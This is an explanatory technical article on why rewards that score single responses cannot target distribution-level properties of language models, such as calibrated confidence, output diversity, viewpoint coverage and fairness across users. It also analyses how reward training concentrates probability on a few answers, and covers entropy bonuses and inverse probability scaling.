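# Distribution-level properties that per-response rewards cannot target in language model training

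## Single responses, output distributions and what rewards measure

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Companies train these models in several stages, and the later stages rely largely on scoring. The model responds to a prompt, a scoring function turns the response into a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Each score depends on one prompt and one response, but some of what people want from a model concerns how it answers across many responses. They want its confidence to match how often it is right, its stories to vary, its answers on disputed questions to cover the views people hold, and its treatment of users to be consistent. Researchers disagree about whether scoring single responses can produce these properties, and about how much it matters when it doesn't.

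### A model as a distribution over responses

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, treats the probability of a whole text as the product of these. For a response y to a prompt x, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, this gives

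π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works by rewards, people call such a rule a policy, hence the π.

A user never sees this distribution, only draws from it. For each position in the response the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token. Software converts the logits into probabilities, picks a token at random according to them, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature, T, divides the logits z before the conversion:

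p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A low temperature piles the probability onto the top-scoring tokens, and a high one flattens it out.

Suppose a model is asked to "Flip a fair coin" and can only respond "Heads" or "Tails". If the logit for "Heads" is higher by 2, the model answers "Heads" 88% of the time at temperature 1, 98% at temperature 0.5 and 73% at temperature 2. No finite temperature brings it to 50%. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, point out that picking tokens at random doesn't make a flip fair unless the model puts the right probability on each side. They also found a practical limit to raising the temperature, because their models began to return random text above 1.5. The gap between logits can be far larger than 2. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*,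 gave OpenAI's GPT-4o prompts that asked for a draw from a stated distribution, and found gaps of more than 14 on some of them. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, so pretraining trains the model to match a distribution. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continued with executive orders and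 a note on the Gregorian calendar.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same next-token training on a collection of prompts with good responses. It teaches the model the question-and-answer format. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the standard recipe in 2022, used roughly ten thousand examples, and later recipes use about a million.

The next stage uses preferences. People, or another model standing in for them, compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these choices to train a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number, higher for the sort of response that people picked. The model in training then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023)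 introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

*Tulu 3* (2024) named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and used it as the final stage of training. In RLVR, a program replaces the reward model. The program might compare the final number in a math solution with the known answer, or test whether a response obeys a constraint in the prompt. The response receives a fixed reward if it passes the check and no reward otherwise.

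Recipes have since become more varied. According to Lambert, the developers of several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, train a set of specialist models with supervised examples and extensive reinforcement learning, then distil them into one model by training it to imitate them. In that last step, the reward affects the final model only indirectly, through the specialists it has already shaped.

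In their standard form, reward models and checking programs each score a whole response y with a single number r(x, y), which depends only on the prompt x and that response.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training language models on rewards. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses (64 in the original experiments), and a reward model or a checking program scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and the original version also divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm then makes responses that scored above the mean more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

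This comparison within a group judges each response, not the group as a whole. Suppose four responses to a mathematics problem earn 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75, so each correct response gets +0.25 and the wrong one gets −0.75. These values are the same whether the three correct responses are identical or three different proofs.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities describe what training does to a distribution. Entropy measures how widely a distribution p spreads its probability:

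H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

It is zero when one response has all the probability and largest when all responses are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution p lies from another, q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

With logarithms to base 2, a model that splits evenly between heads and tails has an entropy of 1 bit. A model that answers "Heads" 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits and a divergence of 0.53 bits from the even split. A model that always answers "Heads" has zero entropy and a divergence of 1 bit. Entropy and divergence add up to 1 bit in each case. Their sum is constant whenever q is uniform, so keeping a model close to a uniform distribution is equivalent to keeping its entropy high. Researchers use the term mode collapse when a prompt has many acceptable answers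 but the entropy still falls towards zero.

The order of p and q matters. The always-heads model is 1 bit from the fair model, but the fair model is infinitely far from the always-heads model because it sometimes answers tails, which the always-heads model never does.

KL divergence enters training as a penalty. Both RLHF and RLVR usually maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over the model's own responses, π_ref is the reference model (the model as it was before reward training) and β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β holds the model near its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. Since the trained model stands first in the divergence, it pays only a finite price for dropping a response that the reference model would sometimes give. It pays without limit for producing one that the reference model never would. The reference model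 is also not a neutral standard. As *DeepSeekMath* describes the usual practice, it is the model after supervised fine-tuning, with whatever habits that stage left in it, and in the paper's iterative version of GRPO each new round takes the current model as its reference.

### Pointwise and distributional properties

The distinction at the root of the whole subject comes from Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, who proposed a way of training towards requirements of both kinds. Suppose someone wants every text from a model to be about sport, and half of the texts to mention a woman. Let φ₁(y) be 1 if text y is about sport and 0 if not, and let φ₂(y) be 1 if it mentions a woman and 0 if not. The requirements are then

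E[φ₁(y)] = 1 and E[φ₂(y)] = 0.5

An average of zeros and ones can reach 1 only if every value is 1, so the requirement about sport applies to each text, and a checker can test the texts one at a time. Khalifa and colleagues call this kind of requirement pointwise. The requirement about women is distributional, because only the collection can meet or violate it. A single report on a women's or men's cup final does neither. Khalifa and colleagues observed that the usual goal of reinforcement learning encourages the pointwise view, because it maximizes rewards computed on individual outputs. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes the same mismatch between a distribution, which is a property of many draws, and standard rewards, which score each response individually.

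In one experiment, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose among five options, with a probability of one half on the first, one half on the last and zero on the three in between. The model chose the first option in all 200 calls. Every response met the pointwise requirement to avoid the middle options, but the responses together failed the distributional requirement to split evenly between the first and last.

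Calibration, diversity, viewpoint coverage and fairness across users are distribution-level properties in the sense that no single response has or lacks them. They differ in what one has to compare to measure them.

Calibration compares a model's confidence with its accuracy over many questions. If a model attaches 80% confidence to each of a thousand answers, about eight hundred should be right, so one wrong answer doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated. Diversity is how much the responses to one prompt differ from each other. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Mistral-7B-Instruct, when asked for a name, chose "Avery" forty times as often as expected from the US population, although "Avery" is a fine answer on its own.

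Viewpoint coverage compares responses with the views of a population, so measuring it requires evidence from outside the model, such as a poll. Fairness across users compares responses to different people. Hu and colleagues mention that, when giving college advice, models disproportionately suggest historically Black colleges if a user's messages imply that the user is Black. Such a list may be good advice for the person who receives it, and the pattern is visible only when the list is compared with those other applicants get. A group of responses to one prompt, like the groups GRPO samples, could show a lack of diversity but not a difference in treatment between users.

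Hu and colleagues classify most of these failures as miscalibration, using the word more broadly than its traditional sense, which concerns confidence and correctness. For any failure, they propose asking what distribution the model produces and what distribution it should match. The second question is harder to answer for many prompts, since nobody knows, for example, what share of stories should end happily.

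### The fair coin

A fair coin is a good test case because the correct distribution is known. Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked several models for single flips, at least 100 times each. Meta's Llama 3 answered heads on all 660 flips at temperatures from 0 to 1. When the prompt specified a fair coin and the temperature was 1, GPT-4 answered heads 89% of the time and Qwen 81%. Jang and colleagues got 85% heads from GPT-4o. People also favor heads first, starting over 80% of the sequences they make up with it. Part of the models' bias may therefore come from human writing, though Llama 3's rate is well above the human one.

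The problem extends beyond coins. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models asked to pick evenly among "left, right, up, down, fire" seemed to pick "up" more often than the other words, and that reordering the words shifted the bias to "left" and "right". *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested eleven models on a range of statistical distributions, and ten of them passed none of the tests when each number came from a separate request.

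Studies seem to conflict on whether the stages after pretraining make models worse at matching a coin's bias. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models without instruction tuning (another name for supervised fine-tuning on prompts and responses) gave about 70% heads almost regardless of the bias described in the prompt, and that instruction-tuned models did somewhat better. Jang and colleagues found the opposite. On a fair coin, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B came within 5 percentage points of an even split, while the instruction-tuned version missed by 41. These results are more compatible than they seem, because the instruction-tuned models in the coin-flip study did markedly better on coins that always land the same way, and simulating such a coin is a pointwise task.

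Jang and colleagues also measured one open model, OLMo 2, after each stage of training. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible), its average error over five sampling tasks was 0.24 after pretraining, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. The error first rose during supervised fine-tuning, before training used any preferences or rewards, so rewards cannot be the whole cause.

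A program that checks each coin-flip response separately can confirm that "Heads" names a side of a coin, but it has to give "Tails" the same mark. Arabi and colleagues point out that sampling has no correct answer to check, since every outcome with a positive probability is a valid draw. Each of Llama 3's 660 answers would therefore earn full marks, as would each answer from a model that split evenly between the two sides.

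## The argument that no fixed score for single responses can specify a distribution

According to the structural argument, no fixed score for single responses can make a fair coin better than every other policy, so a better scoring function would not fix a checking program that cannot tell a fair coin from a one-sided one. The argument rests on a simple fact about averages, so it holds however good the judge is.

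### Expected reward is linear

For a single fixed prompt, π(y | x) and r(x, y) shorten to π(y) and r(y). Training on the reward alone maximizes the average reward over the model's own responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y)

Each probability enters this sum once, multiplied by a constant, so J is linear in π. J is also an average of the scores, so no policy can beat one that always gives the same top-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) drew this conclusion for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If one text has the highest reward, the optimal policy always produces it, and if several texts tie, an optimal policy produces only those.

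Suppose a mixed policy is optimal. Every response it gives must have the top reward, because otherwise shifting probability from a worse response to a better one would raise the average. Every other mixture of those responses therefore has the same average reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes this consequence for verifiable rewards, where all correct responses earn 1. In a small example with three correct responses, a policy that gives them 20%, 44% and 36% of the time has an expected reward of 1, and so does a policy that always gives the first.

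For the coin, let p be the probability of heads. Then

J(p) = p · r(H) + (1 − p) · r(T) = r(T) + p · [r(H) − r(T)]

which is a straight line in p. If heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.99, the line slopes upwards and the best policy is to answer heads every time. If tails earns slightly more, the best policy is always tails. If the two earn the same, the line is level and every value of p ties, from 0 to 1. A straight line never has a single peak in the middle.

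Korbak and colleagues distinguish this problem from faulty rewards and from poor exploration, meaning a failure to try enough responses. Even if r captured human preferences perfectly and training had sampled every possible text, the optimum would still be to produce only the top-scoring text. Using a noisy judge, or a panel whose members disagree, doesn't help either, because only the average score of each response enters J, and that average is a fixed number.

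### The midpoint test

Linearity also gives a quick way to check whether any fixed reward could express a given wish. Take two policies, π₁ and π₂, and a third that follows each of them half of the time. Then

J(½π₁ + ½π₂) = ½J(π₁) + ½J(π₂)

The expected reward of the half-and-half policy is halfway between those of π₁ and π₂, so it cannot be larger than both. This means no r can express the preference of someone who thinks the half-and-half policy is strictly better than both π₁ and π₂. For example, anyone who wants a fair coin ranks it above both always-heads and always-tails, and no r can reproduce that ranking.

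Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove a result of this kind in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a choice between two outcomes and show that a mixed policy's average score must lie between those of the two pure policies, or equal both. Average scores therefore cannot express the objective in their example, which ranks the mixture below both pure policies. The same proof rules out ranking it above both.

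### Singling out and permitting

Saying that a fixed reward r "cannot target" the fair coin means that no r makes the fair policy the only best one. But equal rewards for heads and tails make the fair policy one of the best, so a model that is already fair loses no reward by staying fair.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, state exactly which sets of policies a reward can make optimal. The reward determines a list of best actions for each situation, and the optimal policies are all those that choose only from these lists, with any probabilities. Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability cannot be the only optimal policy, because if all three moves are on the list, playing rock every time is also optimal.

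Permitting a distribution is much weaker than specifying it. The rewards have to tie exactly, and a reward model that outputs real numbers will seldom give two different texts the same score. A tie also does nothing to correct a model that starts with the wrong distribution. If rewards are equal, a model that answers heads 85% of the time earns the same average reward as one that answers heads 50% of the time.

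Skalse and Abate, like Subramani and colleagues, mostly require a reward to rank all policies correctly, as well as having the right optimum. Training on a complicated problem seldom reaches the optimum, so the ranking also has to be right for the imperfect policies that training might produce. For the coin, 60% heads should rank above 70%, and 40% above 30%. A sloping line gets one of these comparisons right and the other wrong, while a level line gets neither right.

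### A share and a target for the share

The requirement from Khalifa and colleagues that half of all texts mention a woman shows where linearity breaks down. With φ(y) again equal to 1 for texts that do so and 0 for the rest, their share is

s(π) = Σ π(y) φ(y)

This share is linear in π. It equals the expected reward when φ is the reward, so a developer can raise it by rewarding mentions or lower it by penalizing them. Without some other force, rewarding mentions pushes the share towards 100% and penalizing them pushes it towards zero.

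The wish that the share equal one half is a different function of π. One way to write it is

−(s − ½)² = −s² + s − ¼

which is 0 when the share is one half and −¼ when it is either 0 or 1. The trouble comes from s². It is the probability that two independent responses both mention a woman, and no fixed score computed from one response at a time has that as its average.

Requiring at least half of the texts to mention a woman, instead of exactly half, doesn't solve the problem. Subramani and colleagues give a proof by contradiction that also applies to this example. A model that always mentions a woman meets the requirement and a model that never does fails it, so texts that mention a woman must receive a higher reward than texts that don't. A model that mentions a woman half of the time also meets the requirement, so its average reward should equal that of the model that always does. But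 its average is halfway between the rewards for the two kinds of text, so the averages can be equal only if both kinds receive the same reward, which contradicts the first step.

### The four properties as functions of the policy

This problem affects diversity, calibration, viewpoint coverage and fairness. A simple measure of diversity is the probability that two independent responses differ, 1 − Σ π(y)². The squares make this measure nonlinear in π, just as the logarithm makes entropy nonlinear.

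For calibration, suppose that a model cannot tell a hundred questions apart, and that the right answer is A for 70 of them and B for the other 30. Its probabilities are calibrated if π(A) = 0.7. A reward of 1 for each correct answer averages 0.7 · π(A) + 0.3 · π(B), which is highest when the model always answers A. That policy is right 70% of the time. The calibrated policy is right only 58% of the time, so here the reward for correctness doesn't even permit calibration. (Confidence that a model states in words is a separate case, because a judge can then score it from one response.)

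For viewpoint coverage, suppose that 60% of a population holds one view, 40% holds the opposite view, and each response argues for one of the two. The aim is for the share of responses arguing for the majority view, s₁, to be 0.6. For fairness across users, suppose that two groups of users are otherwise similar, and let g₁ and g₂ be the shares of responses to each group that have some feature, such as recommending a particular kind of college. The aim is a small gap between g₁ and g₂.

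All four fail the midpoint test. In the table, higher is better. Each pure policy always gives the same response, except for fairness, where one policy gives the feature only to the first group and the other gives it only to the second.

| Property | Function of π | Two pure policies | Half-and-half mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of two responses | 1 − Σ π(y)² | 0 and 0 | 0.5 |
| Calibration | −(π(A) − 0.7)² | −0.09 and −0.49 | −0.04 |
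| Viewpoint coverage | −(s₁ − 0.6)² | −0.16 and −0.36 | −0.01 |
| Fairness across users | −(g₁ − g₂)² | −1 and −1 | 0 |

One could also define coverage by a floor, such as by making the least represented view as common as possible or by maximizing the number of views that reach a minimum share. Skalse and Abate's results cover both definitions. They prove that one reward can replace several only if the overall aim amounts to maximizing a fixed weighted sum of them. Raising the lowest of several average rewards is not such an aim, unless the same one is lowest under every policy. Maximizing the number of average rewards that reach their thresholds isn't either, if some policies reach one of the thresholds and others miss it. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 proof that, under certain conditions, a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its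 members' utilities.

Fairness causes trouble even for a model with no randomness at all. Suppose that the model either always or never recommends a certain college to each of two groups. Two of the four possible policies treat the groups alike (both get the recommendation or neither does) and two don't. Write J(1, 0) for the expected reward when only the first group gets the recommendation, and so on. Then

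J(1, 1) + J(0, 0) = J(1, 0) + J(0, 1)

because both sides add up the same four rewards, with the same weights for the size of each group. Both equal-treatment policies therefore cannot score higher than both of the unequal ones, whatever r is.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study policies without randomness. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of actions, and find tasks of each kind that no ordinary reward captures. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes one of their examples, which reverses the college problem by accepting only policies that act differently in two states.

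Some of these results do not apply to language models, because rewards in this literature ordinarily score each step without memory of earlier ones. Subramani and colleagues show that a reward with memory can favor different actions in two states if the agent keeps passing through both. A reward for a whole response also has this kind of memory, since the judge can compare the response's first paragraph with its last, but the judge still cannot compare what two users received in separate conversations.

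### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective in reinforcement learning, and worked out for each ordered pair whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can. One of the 17, the most general form of per-response reward, can assign any number to each complete run of the agent (for a language model, a prompt and its response) and ranks policies by their average score.

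Ordinary step-by-step rewards, rewards with memory, long-run average rewards and logical formulas that a run either satisfies or violates can all be expressed in this form, so they fail the midpoint test as well. More detailed feedback within a response can make learning easier, but it cannot single out a mixture of responses.

Whether a nonlinear function helps depends on whether it is applied to each response's score or to the average score. For example, a policy produces heads with probability p, heads scores 1, tails scores 0, and f(x) = −(x − ½)². Applying f to each response's score gives heads and tails −¼ each, so every policy ties. Applying f to the average score gives −(p − ½)², which has a single peak at the fair coin. The average of f(r) is linear in the policy π, while f of the average of r need not be.

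Even a function of the average score cannot specify every distribution. With one score, a policy that always gives the middle-scoring response has the same average as a suitable mixture of the others, and Subramani and colleagues use this to find rankings of policies that no function of one average can express. Suppose that rock scores 0, paper 0.5 and scissors 1. An even mixture of the three averages 0.5, but so does always choosing paper. No function of that average can distinguish the two policies, and changing the scores only changes which policies tie.

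Two broad kinds of objective avoid this limit. The first averages several scores separately and then applies a function to the averages. With enough scores, it can express any preference that assigns a number to each distribution over runs. But it may need a separate score for every possible step in the environment, and Subramani and colleagues doubt that this is practical. The second, used in regularized reinforcement learning, adds a term that depends directly on the policy's probabilities, such as its entropy. When rewards are equal, an entropy bonus makes the fair coin the unique optimum, and the same holds for an even choice among rock, paper and scissors.

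Subramani and colleagues conclude that none of the 17 ways of specifying an objective they compare is both highly expressive and easy to optimize with current methods. But Skalse and Abate point out that if the overall objective is a smooth function of several averages, an algorithm can compute its slope and adjust the policy to increase it, so the obstacle is not reinforcement learning itself.

### Whether it is reasonable to want a mixture

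Decision theory offers a reason to doubt that the limit matters. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that someone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms ranks gambles by average utility, with one fixed number for each outcome. Subramani and colleagues note that when only finitely many runs are possible, any ranking of distributions over runs that fixed scores cannot express must violate the continuity or independence axiom. Anyone who accepts both axioms might therefore question whether richer objectives are useful.

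Independence is the axiom that conflicts with wanting a fair coin. It requires that if one gamble is better than another, it remains better after both are mixed with the same third gamble. Suppose someone prefers a fair coin to one that always lands heads. If we mix each equally with a coin that always lands tails, the fair coin becomes a coin with a 25% chance of heads, and the always-heads coin becomes a fair coin. By independence, this person must prefer the 25% coin to the fair one.

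The axiom is persuasive when there is only one gamble and only its result matters. Someone who will read one story may only need that story to be good. But a developer whose model writes a thousand stories for a thousand people may care about the whole collection, and then the outcome is the collection rather than any one story. The developer can satisfy every axiom by assigning a utility to each possible collection, though that utility isn't a per-response reward because it depends on all thousand responses together.

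### Why pretraining can target a distribution

Pretraining seems to be a counterexample, because it matches a distribution although it too scores one text at a time. If q is the distribution of texts in the training data, the average loss is

L(π) = −Σ q(y) log π(y) = H(q) + D(q ‖ π)

The entropy H(q) doesn't depend on the model, and the divergence is zero only when π equals q, so the data distribution is the unique optimum. Korbak and colleagues make the same point when they describe supervised training as minimizing a divergence from the data.

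For data with equal numbers of heads and tails, the average loss is 1 bit if the model gives heads a probability of 0.5. It rises to about 1.74 bits if the model gives heads 0.9, because the loss on each tails is then 3.32 bits. If the model gives tails zero probability, the average loss is infinite.

This loss differs from a per-response reward in two ways. The texts come from the data, so the model cannot improve its average by producing the easier ones more often. The score of a text is also not fixed, because −log π(y) depends on the probability the model gives to y. The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. For example, a forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely gets the best expected score by saying 70%.

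Matching the data requires both drawing the texts from the data and scoring them by log π(y). If the texts come from the data but each has a fixed reward, the average is Σ q(y) r(y), which doesn't depend on the policy, so there is nothing to train. If the score is log π(y) but the texts come from the model, the average is Σ π(y) log π(y), the negative of the model's entropy. Maximizing it minimizes entropy, so the best policy collapses to giving the same response every time.

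Fixed scores can also help to specify a distribution if they are used to weight training data instead of to reward the model's own responses. Suppose a developer collects texts from a fixed source q, gives each a positive weight r(y) and trains the model to imitate them in proportion to the weights. This training maximizes Σ q(y) r(y) log π(y), and the unique optimum is the policy proportional to q(y) · r(y). For example, if q is a fair coin and heads and tails have equal weights, the optimal policy is also a fair coin. The same equal scores used as rewards for the model's own flips would give every coin the same expected reward, regardless of its bias.

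The argument applies to fixed rewards averaged over the model's own responses. It doesn't apply directly to objectives that also contain a KL penalty, which depends on the model's probabilities, or to rewards that the training program recomputes as the policy changes.

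## How reward training concentrates probability on a few answers

A fixed reward cannot make a spread of answers the only optimum, but a model that starts with a spread could keep it if the answers receive equal rewards. In practice, reward training usually narrows the spread. If one answer receives a slightly higher reward than another, training shifts nearly all the probability to it. Even when two correct answers receive equal rewards, the more common one tends to become more likely because of the training algorithm rather than the reward.

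### Unequal rewards

In replicator dynamics, a simple model of training that comes from evolutionary biology, each answer's probability grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ = Σ pⱼ rⱼ

Time t is the number of training steps multiplied by their size. Dividing by pᵢ gives the growth rate of log pᵢ. Subtracting the same expression for another answer j cancels the average reward:

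d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = rᵢ − rⱼ

The log-ratio grows at a constant rate, so the ratio grows exponentially. Suppose two stories start out equally likely and earn rewards of 1 and 0.9. By t = 46, the better one is 99 times as likely as the other. If the rewards are 1 and 0.99, the ratio doesn't reach 99 until t = 460. A smaller difference in reward delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) objected in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* that, under many training algorithms, a single kind of rewarded event, such as writing about weddings, can keep changing the model indefinitely. They proposed an update rule under which a fixed reward moves the policy a fixed distance from its starting point. In a prisoner's dilemma, the standard algorithm PPO drove a small model to a single action, while their rule produced mixed strategies. The formula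 above supports their objection when rewards differ. The evidence for their rule is weaker, because outside the simplest settings they could not tell what policy it converges to.

### Ties between correct answers

Under replicator dynamics, two answers with equal rewards keep the same ratio forever. But training software adjusts the parameters behind the logits, not the probabilities themselves. In the simplest case each answer has its own logit zᵢ, and the gradient of the expected reward is

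∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

Replicator dynamics corresponds to changing each logit by rᵢ − r̄, without the factor pᵢ. That factor gives common answers larger updates. Suppose that A and B are correct and C is wrong:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Logit change, replicator dynamics | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| Logit change, softmax gradient | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.16 |

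After one softmax step of size 1, A has 53.1%, B 30.6% and C 16.4%. Both correct answers have become more likely, but the ratio of A to B has also increased. If training continues along the exact gradient, A has 78% and B 21% when C falls to 1%. When C reaches 0.1%, A has 90% and B less than 10%. Under replicator dynamics, A would end with 62.5% and B with 37.5%, the same ratio as at the start.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper at the ICML conference, build their case on this gradient. They assume that the reward arrives only at the end and depends only on the final outcome, that each outcome has its own logit, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Writing aᵢ for rᵢ − r̄, their theorem is

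d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The theorem supports a weaker claim than Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is inevitable even with equal rewards. If every outcome has the same reward, every a is zero and the probabilities don't change. In the three-answer example, the term that separates A from B is (p_A − p_B) · p_C, which shrinks toward zero as the wrong answer, C, becomes less likely. Reducing C from 1% to 0.1% takes about eight times as long as reducing it from 20% to 1%. A's lead over B grows without limit, but ever more slowly, not exponentially as they argue.

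Their claim that the starting values of pᵢaᵢ determine which outcome wins is wrong when one outcome is strictly best. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that the exact softmax gradient eventually reaches the optimum. A common answer can gain on a rarer, optimal one for a while, but the optimal answer eventually overtakes it.

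Real networks share parameters between answers, so neither set of dynamics describes them exactly. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, use the replicator version and find that, on average, GRPO preserves the ratios between the probabilities of correct solutions, while DPO evens out those probabilities. STaR, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, eventually concentrates probability on a single correct solution.

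### Drift from finite samples

Training programs estimate the gradient from sampled responses, so each update is partly random. A group of ten responses from the three-answer model contains five A's, three B's and two C's on average, but about 3% of groups contain no B at all. Such a group raises A's logit and leaves B's unchanged.

Chance errors tend to concentrate probability even when they favor no answer on average. If A and B start at 50% each and a random step moves their log-ratio by 1 in either direction, the split becomes 73–27 or 27–73. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove a general version for a basic algorithm that rewards each correct response with 1. Once only correct answers remain, the expected change in every logit is zero, yet the expected divergence from an even split never falls. They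 also trained a small transformer to find paths through a graph of 100 nodes. After it reached 100% accuracy on the training problems, the variety of its paths kept falling until it gave only one per problem.

GRPO stops learning at that point because every response in a group is correct and gets the same reward. It can still lose variety earlier, while groups contain both right and wrong responses. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, ran GRPO on a toy model with three correct outputs. Even when all three started out equally likely, one came to dominate, and which one was random.

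Recovery becomes harder as an answer gets rarer. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups of 16, and one with 0.1% appears in under 2%. Most updates then contain nothing that could bring it back. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar model this process with the kind of equation biologists use for genetic drift, in which a gene variant can take over a population without being any better than the others.

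### Whether entropy prevents collapse

Sinha and colleagues describe collapse as independent of the exploration strategy, the algorithm and any entropy bonus. But they state their theorem with the condition "as long as the objective remains expected return", and an entropy bonus changes the objective. With a bonus of weight τ, the replicator equation becomes

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (rᵢ − rⱼ) − τ log(pᵢ / pⱼ)

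The new term pulls the two answers towards equal probability, so the log-ratio settles at (rᵢ − rⱼ)/τ instead of growing forever. Tied answers end up equally likely. In the three-answer example with τ = 0.2, A and B finish with 49.8% each and C with 0.3%. Mei and colleagues prove that the softmax gradient also converges exponentially fast to this kind of optimum. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends the result to some problems with continuous states and actions. Collapse is therefore not inevitable when training includes an entropy bonus.

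Entropy bonuses are still hard to use on language models. With a bonus of weight τ, each wrong response keeps exp(−1/τ) times the probability of a correct one at the optimum, and wrong responses vastly outnumber correct ones. If there are a million wrong responses for each correct one, τ must be below about 0.07 for the correct responses to have at least half the total probability. A weight that small pulls only weakly towards an even split, and Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar find that sampling noise can still concentrate the policy.

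Spreading probability evenly over responses also may not spread it evenly over answers, because more responses can lead to one answer than to another. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached the first endpoint almost every time. Even a uniform choice among the 42 paths would lead there 83% of the time.

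### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

Sinha and colleagues propose to cancel the factor pᵢ by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. They call this inverse probability scaling (IPS). The training program updates the divisor as the policy changes, but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. The logits then follow

dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢR, where R = Σ rⱼ

In the three-answer example R is 2, so the changes are 0 for A, +0.4 for B and −0.4 for C. Training ends with A and B at 50% each. In general, probabilities become proportional to rewards. This target suits right-or-wrong rewards better than graded ones. An answer that scores 0.5 gets half the probability of one that scores 1, so many mediocre answers could together leave little probability for a few excellent ones.

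The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the sampled group, and sets a minimum on the estimate so that rare outcomes don't receive enormous rewards. In a group with five A's, three B's and two C's, each A receives 2 and each B receives 3.33, so both answers receive 10 in total. A response's reward now depends on the rest of its group, and the program must recognize when two responses give the same outcome.

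Sinha and colleagues tested the method on Google's Gemma 3 4B with HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems, each with a known list of valid solutions. They compared it with GRPO and with FlowRL, which is designed to match a distribution of rewards. All three also had a KL penalty. The table shows the share of valid solutions that appeared in each trained model's samples.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
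|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These are large gains over other trained models, but without figures for the model before training, we can't tell how much variety GRPO removed. The gains also depend on tuning. On causal graphs, IPS-GRPO recovered only 18% with groups of 4, up to 44% with groups of 16, and 26% to 35% with groups of 32.

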